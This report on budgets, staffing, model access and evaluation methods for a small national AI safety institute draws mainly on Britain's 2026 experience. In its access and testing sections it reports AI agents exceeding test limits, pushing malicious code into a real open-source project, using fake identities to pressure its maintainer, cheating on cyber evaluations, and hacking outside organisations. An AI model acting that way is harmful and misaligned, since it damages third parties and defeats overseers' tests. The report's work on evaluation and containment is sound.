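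Grants pay for research that an institute's own staff have no time to do. The UK government gave its institute a £5 million fund for research on AI security, with up to £200,000 for each project. A £200,000 grant would use about 5% of the Australian institute's average annual budget. A small institute can therefore afford a few grants or a few more employees, but would struggle to afford both.

Administration covers recruitment, contracts, legal advice and answers to parliament. Much of this work is the same for a small institute as for a large one, which is a reason to place a small institute inside a larger organisation that already does it.

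### Payment in credits

AI companies can also contribute credits, which are prepaid use of their own models. Britain is trying this with a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the UK institute. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will contribute £100 million, OpenAI £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits. Both companies also promise access to their models, and Anthropic promises technical support.

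The credits could be worth twice as much as the public money, and about three times the UK institute's annual budget. But they are worth less than the same amount in cash, because the lab can't pay a biologist with them or use Anthropic's credits on a competitor's model. Providing the credits may cost the companies much less than £200 million if they value them at the prices they charge customers.

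The offer would tempt a small institute, since just 1% of those credits would be worth about half of the Australian institute's average annual budget. But an institute that relies on a company's credits may hesitate to publish a damaging finding about that company. The British lab faces less of this risk because its job is to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments, not to judge its donors' products. An evaluation institute could reduce the risk by accepting credits only for tests of the donor's own models and keeping enough cash to continue its work if the donor withdrew them.

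### Pay and recruitment

Civil services usually set pay by grade, so an engineer earns about as much as an equally senior policy official. AI companies may offer the same engineer many times more. Britain has loosened the usual limits for its institute, which pays up to £145,000 (about $195,000), a high salary for a government job. Even so, The Indian Express reports that many of the institute's staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars to work there.

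According to the Centre for Future Generations, the institute made up some of the difference through its flexible, startup-like structure, which drew on lessons from the pandemic, and strong support from Sunak as prime minister. In its first 81 days, the original taskforce recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. Some staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty", a limited period of public service. Others join early in their careers. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is 25 and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard.

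Smaller countries will find parts of this hard to copy. The UK institute can offer recruits work on models that almost nobody outside the companies has seen, which probably makes up for a good deal of salary. Staff on tours of duty also eventually leave, and while a team of 100 can cover for three departures, a team of twelve might lose its only expert on biological risks.

Conflict-of-interest rules can cost recruits more than the lower salary. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the UK institute and now chairs it, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his shares after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By the time The Indian Express reported on the sale, it looked as if it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few governments can compensate recruits for giving up gains that large, but an institute whose staff own shares in the companies they test would struggle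 to convince people that its results are honest.

Germany has so far avoided the recruitment problem by borrowing staff from two existing authorities. This is quick, but it brings in no one from outside government.

Australia also looked inside government for its first senior appointment and chose Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led the air force's work on AI. The institute was still recruiting when the minister appeared before the Senate. Its work has since grown, and under plans reported in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a new regulator will enforce mandatory safety rules while the institute carries out independent assessments of models. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked in response, "Where are those people in the plan?"

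### What A$7.5 million a year could buy

The Australian institute's A$29.9 million comes to about A$7.5 million a year. The number of specialists it could employ is roughly what remains after paying for computing, facilities, contractors, grants and administration, divided by the full cost of one specialist.

Both costs are uncertain, so the table below uses three assumed values for each. The middle value for a specialist, A$280,000, is roughly the British pay ceiling in Australian dollars. The highest adds 50% to that for pensions, equipment and other overheads, and the lowest assumes mostly junior staff on ordinary government pay. The results are rounded down to whole people.

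| Full cost of one specialist | A$1m a year for everything else | A$2.5m for everything else | A$4m for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$200,000 | 32 | 25 | 17 |
| A$280,000 | 23 | 17 | 12 |
| A$420,000 | 15 | 11 | 8 |

A budget of A$7.5 million could support anywhere from 8 to 32 staff. The top of that range is unlikely, because it would require low-paid staff with almost no computing. A team of 11 to 17 seems more realistic. Dudley-Nicholson gives the UK institute's budget as A$120 million a year, or about A$1.2 million for each of its roughly 100 employees. At that rate, A$7.5 million would support only six people.

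First-year funding is below the average, at A$3.5 million. If A$1 million of that went on everything except staff, the institute could employ eight specialists at A$280,000 each. Funding averages A$8.8 million over the other three years, which would be enough for 22 specialists if A$2.5 million a year went on everything else.

The Indian Express found four people working on the anthrax test alone. An institute with 17 specialists could run four groups of that size, with one person left to manage them and brief ministers, so it would have to choose a few risks and rely on other countries' tests for the rest.

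### A ministry unit, a funding hub or an existing agency

Australia put its institute inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department already has lawyers, offices and a payroll, so more of the budget can go on specialists, who can also advise the minister directly. But the institute may have to hire under the department's ordinary rules, and officials may be reluctant to publish findings that embarrass their own minister. Ayres said he had no doubts about the department's ability to give him "frank and fearless advice", but the public could not judge the institute's independence from advice given in private.

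Canada's institute is closer to a funding hub. An office in the innovation ministry handles policy and international relations, while research is done through agreements with CIFAR and the National Research Council. This gives the government access to academics who would never take a civil-service job, and it doesn't have to compete with AI companies for them. But the arrangement works poorly in emergencies, because an academic with a two-year grant to study a question of her own choosing can't drop it when a minister urgently needs advice on a new model. The government directs the research council's projects itself, which helps. The institute has also recently moved towards doing more of its own evaluations, which suggests that Canada also saw a need for people it could call on quickly.

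Singapore and the EU gave the role to bodies that already existed. This may be the cheapest way to start, because the host has already paid most of the fixed costs, but the EU took the AI Office's €46.5 million from existing budgets, presumably at the expense of other work. The Centre for Future Generations thought such bodies would benefit from established expertise but could be more bureaucratic, and it contrasted the AI Office's slow start with the speed of the British taskforce. However, the choice between a new body and an old one explains only part of the difference in speed, even among the Centre's own examples. Singapore had already tested the safeguards of a frontier model by 2024, while the United States and Japan, which were building new institutes, moved more slowly than Britain.

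Britain chose yet another form for its biosecurity lab, an independent non-profit that can accept philanthropic money as well as public funds. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees this as part of a wider strategy of creating institutions outside existing departments. Such a body can probably pay specialists more freely than a ministry, but ministers have less control over what it does, and it may find it harder to get secret information from intelligence agencies.

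A country that mainly wants someone to interpret foreign test results should probably choose a ministry unit or an existing cybersecurity agency, because the work depends on close contact with officials. A funding hub makes more sense where universities are strong and the government wants new methods more than quick answers.

### Duplication

Every new AI body needs some of the same specialists, so a government that creates several may compete with itself to hire them. Britain's October announcements put £70 million into a centre that will look for cyber vulnerabilities and £100 million into the biosecurity lab. The budget that followed added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate cases of AI agents going out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The UK institute already works on all three subjects.

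The tasks overlap less than the subjects do. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is different from using a model to detect an outbreak, and investigating an incident is different from running an experiment. Britain can perhaps maintain separate teams for each, but in a country whose institute has only 15 specialists, dividing them among three bodies would leave each with too few people to run a serious test.

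Australia is at some risk of this duplication. Besides the institute and the planned regulator, it has a National AI Centre and an AI office to coordinate oversight, which the prime minister announced earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The national science agency, CSIRO, also works with the institute on keeping AI systems in line with their users' goals. The plan for the institute to assess models for the regulator is a sensible way to limit the overlap, since the regulator can then hire lawyers and investigators and leave technical testing to the institute.

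### The argument for more money

Many specialists think Australia's budget is far too small. In January 2026 the think tank Good Ancestors surveyed 139 AI safety professionals, and 77% of them recommended at least A$25 million a year, according to Failure First. More than half wanted over A$50 million. At the British rate of spending per employee, A$25 million would support about 20 people and A$50 million about 40. The respondents know the work, but they also believe it is important and might be paid to do it, so the survey is better evidence of what a full testing programme would need than of whether Australia should have one.

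In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the member of parliament Kate Chaney asks for A$100 million a year, which would bring Australia close to the British institute's funding before the October increase. She points out that this is tiny beside a federal budget of A$735 billion, but so is almost any programme of this size, and the comparison doesn't show what the money would achieve. Her comparison with Britain is more useful. She says the UK institute gets 16 times as much as Australia's, which matches Dudley-Nicholson's figures. The October money could raise the ratio to about 25 or more, depending on how quickly Britain spends it.

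Weatherall compares the institutes' budgets with the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, more than 200 times the UK institute's annual budget. But testing a model costs much less than building one, so an institute needs only enough money to hire people who understand the models and to run the models many times.

In the Senate, the independent senator David Pocock asked why Australia was spending so little compared with the UK and Canada. Ayres replied that the investment was "substantial", that the institute was only one element of a three-part national plan, and that its capability would grow over time. He added that the government was setting it up much like the British and Canadian institutes, inside the relevant department. That last point is a fair answer about the institute's form, but Pocock had asked about its size. The budget allows for some growth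 after the first year, but the government set it before deciding that the institute would assess models for a regulator. A staff of 15 or 20 would struggle to do that work while also monitoring the frontier and advising ministers.

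## How an institute gets access to frontier models and how it can lose it

A bigger budget would let the Australian institute hire more staff and buy more computing, but it would not secure access to unreleased models. Developers decide who may test those models, and in 2026 the US government began to influence the decision too. The kind of access matters as much as the timing, because testing a public chatbot does not show what the same model can do without its safeguards.

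### What each kind of access can show

Any institute can test the chatbot that a company offers to the public. Testers can find out how it answers ordinary users in any language and whether disguised requests get past its safeguards. That may be enough for a government deciding whether civil servants can use it. But when the chatbot refuses to write malicious code, testers can't tell whether the model is unable to write it or has only been trained to refuse. The company can also change the product at any time, so earlier results may no longer hold.

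A programming interface lets testers send prompts to the model from their own software. They can connect the model to tools, run a task hundreds of times and report a success rate. Developers sell this access, so an institute usually doesn't need special permission, although a developer may suspend an account that keeps sending dangerous requests. The model's safeguards normally still apply, so a low score could mean either that the model can't do the task or that the safeguards blocked it.

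To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with its safeguards reduced or switched off. The UK institute had such versions for a test it described on 1 December 2026. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With safeguards on, all three might have refused, and the institute would have missed this difference. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be able to do more. But the test doesn't show what a criminal could do with an ordinary account. It also doesn't show that either Astra model could get past a real company's security team, because the simulated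 network had none.

Pre-release access mainly gives an institute more time. If testers find a serious problem, the company can fix it and the government can warn banks or hospitals before the public gets the model. But the company may still be changing the model during testing, so the results may not fully describe the version that customers receive. The UK institute's 2025 study of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used a pre-release snapshot.

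Internal reasoning records are the intermediate steps that many models write before they answer or act. Developers often show customers only a summary. The full record can help testers work out why a model did something, which matters because a high score can be misleading. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A reasoning record might show a model planning to cheat or noticing that it is in a test. A record without such signs doesn't rule out a plan to cheat, because models don't always write down what drives their behaviour.

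The deepest access is to the weights, the model's trained parameters. Testers who have them can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it and run it for as long as they like without the developer watching. They can also check whether a safeguard survives a determined attempt to remove it. In October 2026 the UK institute studied open protein models whose developers had filtered the training data as a safeguard. The filtering worked, but further training might undo it. Testers can't learn from the weights what data a company used or how the filters around its commercial product behave. Developers have strong reasons to withhold the weights of a closed model, since anyone who copied them could run the model without paying.

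A developer can combine these kinds of access in different ways, such as offering a model before release but with all its safeguards on, or switching the safeguards off only after launch. An agreement therefore needs to specify the model's configuration as well as the date of access, and the institute should state in its report which configuration it used. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), for example, reports that the two models involved were in configurations that customers could not buy.

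### What developers gain and what they fear

The UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It relies on voluntary agreements. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said that the institute had tested more than 30 models on this basis since November 2023, some before release and some after. The institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026.

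The US centre works in much the same way. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, mentions newer agreements on testing before release.

Developers have good reasons to sign. They know their models better than any government does, but they know less about how hostile states and criminals operate. The UK institute has staff from the intelligence agencies, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of the network in its December test. Companies would also much rather learn of a way past their safeguards from an institute than from a criminal. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute has found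 major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. Earlier in 2026 its researchers published an automated method for getting past the strongest safeguards.

Speed also helps an institute get access. If it can return useful results within days, its testing fits into a launch schedule and the company doesn't have to consider a month's delay. The company gains credibility too, because it can tell customers that a government has tested its model. Google DeepMind (2025) describes work with independent outside experts as essential to responsible development.

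A small institute can't offer all of this, but its knowledge of local languages and systems may give a developer a reason to add it as a tester instead of relying on the UK's institute alone.

Each additional tester also brings risks for the developer. A leak could expose the model or the company's technical secrets, a slow test could delay a launch, and a bad result could be reported in the press. The UK institute gave developers another reason for caution in late July 2026, when agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the limits of a cyber test. Dunton reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it.

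The AI Security Institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute shut down every run within an hour of the alert and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, a person rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations.

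Developers may now want evidence that a tester can contain a dangerous model before they agree to switch off its safeguards. The UK institute published an account of its security changes in October. A small institute would have to meet a similar standard, so it may need secure facilities that strain its budget to get the most useful kind of access.

### Closeness to industry

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in February 2025 that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. Relying on those partnerships is also the institute's main weakness as an independent judge. A company that dislikes a report can offer less access next time, so staff might soften the wording, wait until after a launch to publish, or choose questions the company is happy to help with.

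Secrecy makes it harder to see whether companies are giving an institute access to their models. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google's Gemini 3. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests. There may be good commercial reasons for this, but a company's reputation doesn't suffer for withholding a model if the public never learns of it.

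The institute's publications give some reassurance. Its August account of the cyber incident named the models and included behaviour that embarrassed both companies. On 28 September, while its access to new American models was in doubt, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards for the December report, so at least one developer has tolerated public criticism. This evidence is limited because outsiders can't examine findings that the institute chose not to publish.

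An institute could protect itself by agreeing with the developer that the developer may correct errors in a report and remove dangerous technical details, but may not veto it. The institute could also publish a yearly list of the models it asked for and did not get. A developer might refuse those terms to a small institute that needs access more than the developer needs its tests, which is a reason to settle them before the first test.

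### The British dispute of 2026

The UK institute began 2026 with the best access of any middle-power body but lost part of it within months. In April it was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed the German government. In June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with pre-release access to both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model meant for the public.

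By then the US government had intervened. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company announced that it had received an export-control order to block foreign nationals from both, SC Media reported. One model was on general sale and the other was restricted, so for a time even an institute with money could not have counted on buying access. The government later allowed organisations on an approved list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press. The UK institute was testing the model by late July.

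Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September for approved partners in the United States, but did not give it to the UK institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, so any link to the July incident is a guess. Anthropic said in its public announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access.

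The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express. He also noted that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes his argument that the institute's relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". On this view, the institute can miss some companies' models as long as it sees each major advance.

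Testing another company's model can help an institute judge how capable AI has become, but it is less useful for learning how a particular model behaves. In a newer assessment by Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, although the company cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The UK institute had seen Mythos 5 misbehave in July. Without access to the new version, it couldn't check before release whether the improvement was real, and tests of an OpenAI model could not have answered that question.

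On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The public account rests largely on unnamed officials, including a British one who confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Each company declined to comment to at least one of the two outlets, and the White House did not reply.

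A request to wait can have the same effect as a ban, because if the American review ends on launch day, no time remains for a British test before release. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but neither company had confirmed it to Kelly.

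The US government then reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by then the AI minister, said in a speech that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". A public statement by a named minister is firmer evidence than the earlier reports. But Argon is a Google model, and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, so it is unclear from his speech whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

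Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond that model. Narayan did not present the outcome as secure, saying that a country that relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

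The December test confirms that the institute again had access to a leading OpenAI model with its safeguards off. The results cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether Anthropic has returned to its earlier practice. The institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models.

The US centre that might be expected to do the first review, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has become less open. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two unnamed former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only Washington would review frontier models. If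 that happened and the centre published nothing, other governments might never see the results of the reviews they were waiting for.

The dispute shows that an institute now needs both the developer's consent and the tolerance of the developer's home government, since an agreement with Anthropic doesn't bind the White House. Britain's money and record did not prevent the interruption, though they may have helped end it, along with political effort. The Telegraph credited Narayan with lobbying for the reversal, and he said that a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Few smaller countries have comparable resources or political influence, so most should probably plan for longer interruptions.

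### Access for the EU and smaller institutes

The EU has a far larger market than Britain, but it waited months for access to one model. After EU lobbying, Anthropic proposed in late May 2026 to give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then argued over the type and scope of access, and American export restrictions complicated the talks. By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier.

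ENISA is a cybersecurity agency rather than an AI safety institute, which may have helped because Anthropic was offering Mythos mainly to organisations that could find and repair security flaws. Germany's cybersecurity agency could make a similar case, but in late October it was still only in contact with Anthropic about the model. Singapore had tested the safeguards of a frontier model by 2024, so a small country can get some access. But that kind of test requires less from a developer than providing an unreleased model with the safeguards off.

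A smaller institute may also learn through a partner. The Australian and UK institutes agreed in May 2026 to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. Findings are easier to share than models, because a developer that gives the UK institute access to a model has not necessarily agreed to give the Australian institute access too. The 2024 partnership agreement between the UK and US institutes explicitly covered sharing model access.

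### Open-weight models as a fallback

An institute that can't get a restricted model can download the nearest open-weight equivalent. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The shorter gap makes open-weight models a better substitute than they used to be, at least for studying cyberattacks. The lag may be different for biology and other risks.

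The European experience strengthens the case for the fallback. ENISA got Mythos 5 about three months after its launch. If an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities appears four to seven months after a closed one, negotiating may have gained ENISA only one to four months. This estimate is rough because the usual lag may not hold for a model as strong as Mythos. The British and American institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it still trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

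Being several months behind can also matter a great deal. The UK institute's July tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at the institute's hardest network. By early September the institute had access to GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded every time. A government whose best model matched GPT-5.6 Sol might have told companies that a well-defended network was safe from unaided AI just as that advice was becoming outdated.

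Late tests are most useful in preparing for attacks by ordinary criminals. A developer can restrict a closed model, monitor its users and block their accounts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A capability may therefore become cheap and hard to control when an open-weight model matches it. An institute that tests that model within a week of its release can tell banks and hospitals what capabilities attackers are about to have. The UK AI Security Institute tests open models partly for this reason. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says such models help it understand how capabilities spread.

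Open-weight models also let a small institute do work that it could not do with a closed model. It can test the model on a copy of a national system without sending sensitive information to a foreign company, and repeat the test on the same version a year later. Its staff can practise with safeguards removed, build their tests and find their mistakes before they approach a developer. The results can also help them judge a company's claims. If an open-weight model already completes a task that the company says its newer, stronger model cannot do, officials have good reason to ask how the company ran its test.

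But testing a substitute can't show how another company's model behaves or how well that company's safeguards work. The large difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's simulations suggests that even two versions from one developer can behave very differently. Late testing also leaves no chance to fix problems before release, and some harm occurs while a model is still under its developer's control. Tests of later open-weight models could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from hacking the research platform Hugging Face, or Anthropic's models from hacking three organisations, which the company disclosed in July.

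Falling back on open-weight models also depends on goodwill, since GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies that could decide to keep their next models closed. An institute would then have to work with older models, but it would keep the copies it had downloaded.

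## Testing models with a small team

Once an institute has a model to test, its main limits are staff, time and the quality of its tests. Asking a model a few hundred questions costs very little, but choosing the right questions, getting the model's best performance and interpreting the answers all take people who are hard to hire. A few kinds of test also need facilities that most small institutes could not afford.

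### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation should start from a decision that somebody has to make. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security advises evaluators with few resources to settle what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. For example, if a health ministry would buy a chatbot for its patient helpline regardless of the test score, it would waste money on the test. Answering these questions requires no equipment, but it does require someone who understands both the ministry and the models.

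The testers then have to turn the risk into something they can measure. They can test "Does it give correct advice on doses when patients ask in Korean?" because it has right and wrong answers, but "Is it safe for patients?" is too vague. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends writing this definition down in advance, including what it leaves out, because it limits what anyone can later claim. For example, a chatbot that passes the dose test may still give terrible advice to someone in a mental health crisis.

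Many of the tasks can come from public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of tasks with a scoring method. The Network advises testers to inspect the questions by hand and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, since a test that every strong model passes doesn't reveal differences between them. It also warns that a model may have been trained on a public benchmark and so score higher than it would on new questions. Writing new tasks avoids this problem but takes specialists' time. For the dose test, an institute might need a pharmacist for several weeks, and would then have to keep the questions and answers private.

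The next step, which evaluators call elicitation, is to set up tools, prompts and limits so that the model performs as well as it can. A model may fail because it misread the prompt, refused the request, lacked a calculator or reached its token limit. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and developers charge for them. The token limit matters far more than it used to. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of the institute's cyber tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

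The choice of limit can change a report's overall conclusion. UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete cyber tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With 50 million, they could complete tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. Other testers limit steps and time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a public benchmark, allows two hours and either 150 or 500 steps, depending on the task. A model that fails under any such limit may be unable to do the task, or may only have run out of tokens, steps or time. The effect of the limit is weak in some fields, which helps testers with small budgets. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual limit.

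A new team will probably make the most mistakes in elicitation. The work takes engineers who have watched many models fail and can guess why, and prompts that suit one model may not suit the next. A team can also tune its prompts so closely to the test that the score no longer predicts performance on anything else.

Testers then run each task several times, because a model's answers vary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from the UK institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave each model five attempts at every task under each set of conditions. Individual runs are cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, the institute's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Tests of agents, which are models that take actions with tools, also need a secure environment that the agent can't leave. A small institute can hardly treat this as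 optional after the July incident, in which agents in the UK institute's own tests targeted a real software project.

Scoring is almost free where a program can check the result, for example by running the model's code. McFadyen and colleagues could do this for five of their seven benchmarks. Another AI model marked the other two, which asked for written answers. AI marking is fast but unreliable for complicated behaviour. In one exercise the AI Security Institute described, two AI graders disagreed with human graders about the safety of agents' actions in roughly 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages the AI graders were more lenient. With errors that large, a gap of a few points between two models means very little. People who speak the language being tested have to check a sample of the marks, and a small country can find speakers of its own language more easily than the institute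 in London can.

A score also needs a human comparison. If a model solves 40% of a set of problems, a minister will want to know whether a student would solve 10% or 90%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the UK AI Security Institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its basic cyber suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Even this well-funded institute has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. Timing five experts on a 20-hour exercise would take 100 hours of specialist work, so a small institute will usually have to use someone else's timings, which it can do only if it uses the same tasks.

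The last step is the report, which should give the exact model version, settings, token limit, number of runs and scoring method. The Canadian institute, writing for the Network, argued for as much openness as possible, except about material that would help an attacker or spoil the test for later use. Free guidance covers much of the procedure. It includes the Network's document, a US draft on automated benchmarks (introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*) and a guide to the statistics (introduced in NIST's *New Report*). But the Network's guidance does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). A small institute may need experienced staff most for those two jobs.

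### Inspect, the free software from Britain

Software used to be another large cost, because each team wrote its own. In May 2024 the UK institute began letting anyone use and change Inspect, the program that runs many of its evaluations. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a rule for scoring. Inspect sends the tasks to the chosen model, gives it any tools it needs, records every step and calculates the results. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the software has built-in parts for long conversations, tool use and scoring by another model, and outsiders can add their own. A team that has built a test can run it on the next model with little extra work.

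A companion collection, Inspect Evals, holds ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. The institute built it with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). The collection had only dozens of tests when it was announced and now has more than 200.

Other evaluators now rely on Inspect. METR, a research non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI models can complete, built its own testing platform on it. Apollo Research decided to switch to Inspect after a three-month trial, although it had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists avoiding duplicated work among the reasons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* says that other governments' institutions also use Inspect, but does not name them.

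The Engineering Playbook, released in 2026, explains how to support tests by containing models that run untrusted code, tracking spending on developers' services, and hosting large open-weight models. Apollo said that some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. An institute with 12 specialists would free a sixth of its staff for a year if two of its engineers didn't have to do such work.

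Inspect does not provide private test questions, a secure building or biologists. It is also widely used, so an error in a shared test or a poor default setting could produce the same wrong result in several countries, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Institutes can partly check their results with Singapore's Moonshot, another free tool with built-in benchmarks, but checking some results by hand would catch more errors.

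### What ten attempts can show

A few test runs can reveal a lot about a model's abilities, as the UK AI Security Institute's network attack exercise shows. The exercise, called "The Last Ones", simulates a small company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the same model then succeeded in 6 of 10.

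Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If one version succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10, the true rate may not have doubled. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives a range of about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. The two ranges overlap widely. If both versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

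The newer version is probably better. The stronger evidence for this is that it also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier version had never finished it.

The table shows how slowly the range narrows for a model that succeeds 30% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute gives costs for runs of up to 50 million tokens, but the network attack allows 100 million, so the table's costs of $20 and $120 per run are double the published average and maximum. Testing a new model with high prices could cost more.

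| Attempts | Successes | 95% range for the true rate | Cost at $20 a run | Cost at $120 a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11–60% | $200 | $1,200 |
| 20 | 6 | 15–52% | $400 | $2,400 |
| 40 | 12 | 18–45% | $800 | $4,800 |
| 80 | 24 | 21–41% | $1,600 | $9,600 |

Estimating a 30% rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 runs. Halving that margin to five points would take about four times as many. Testers would need roughly 42 runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

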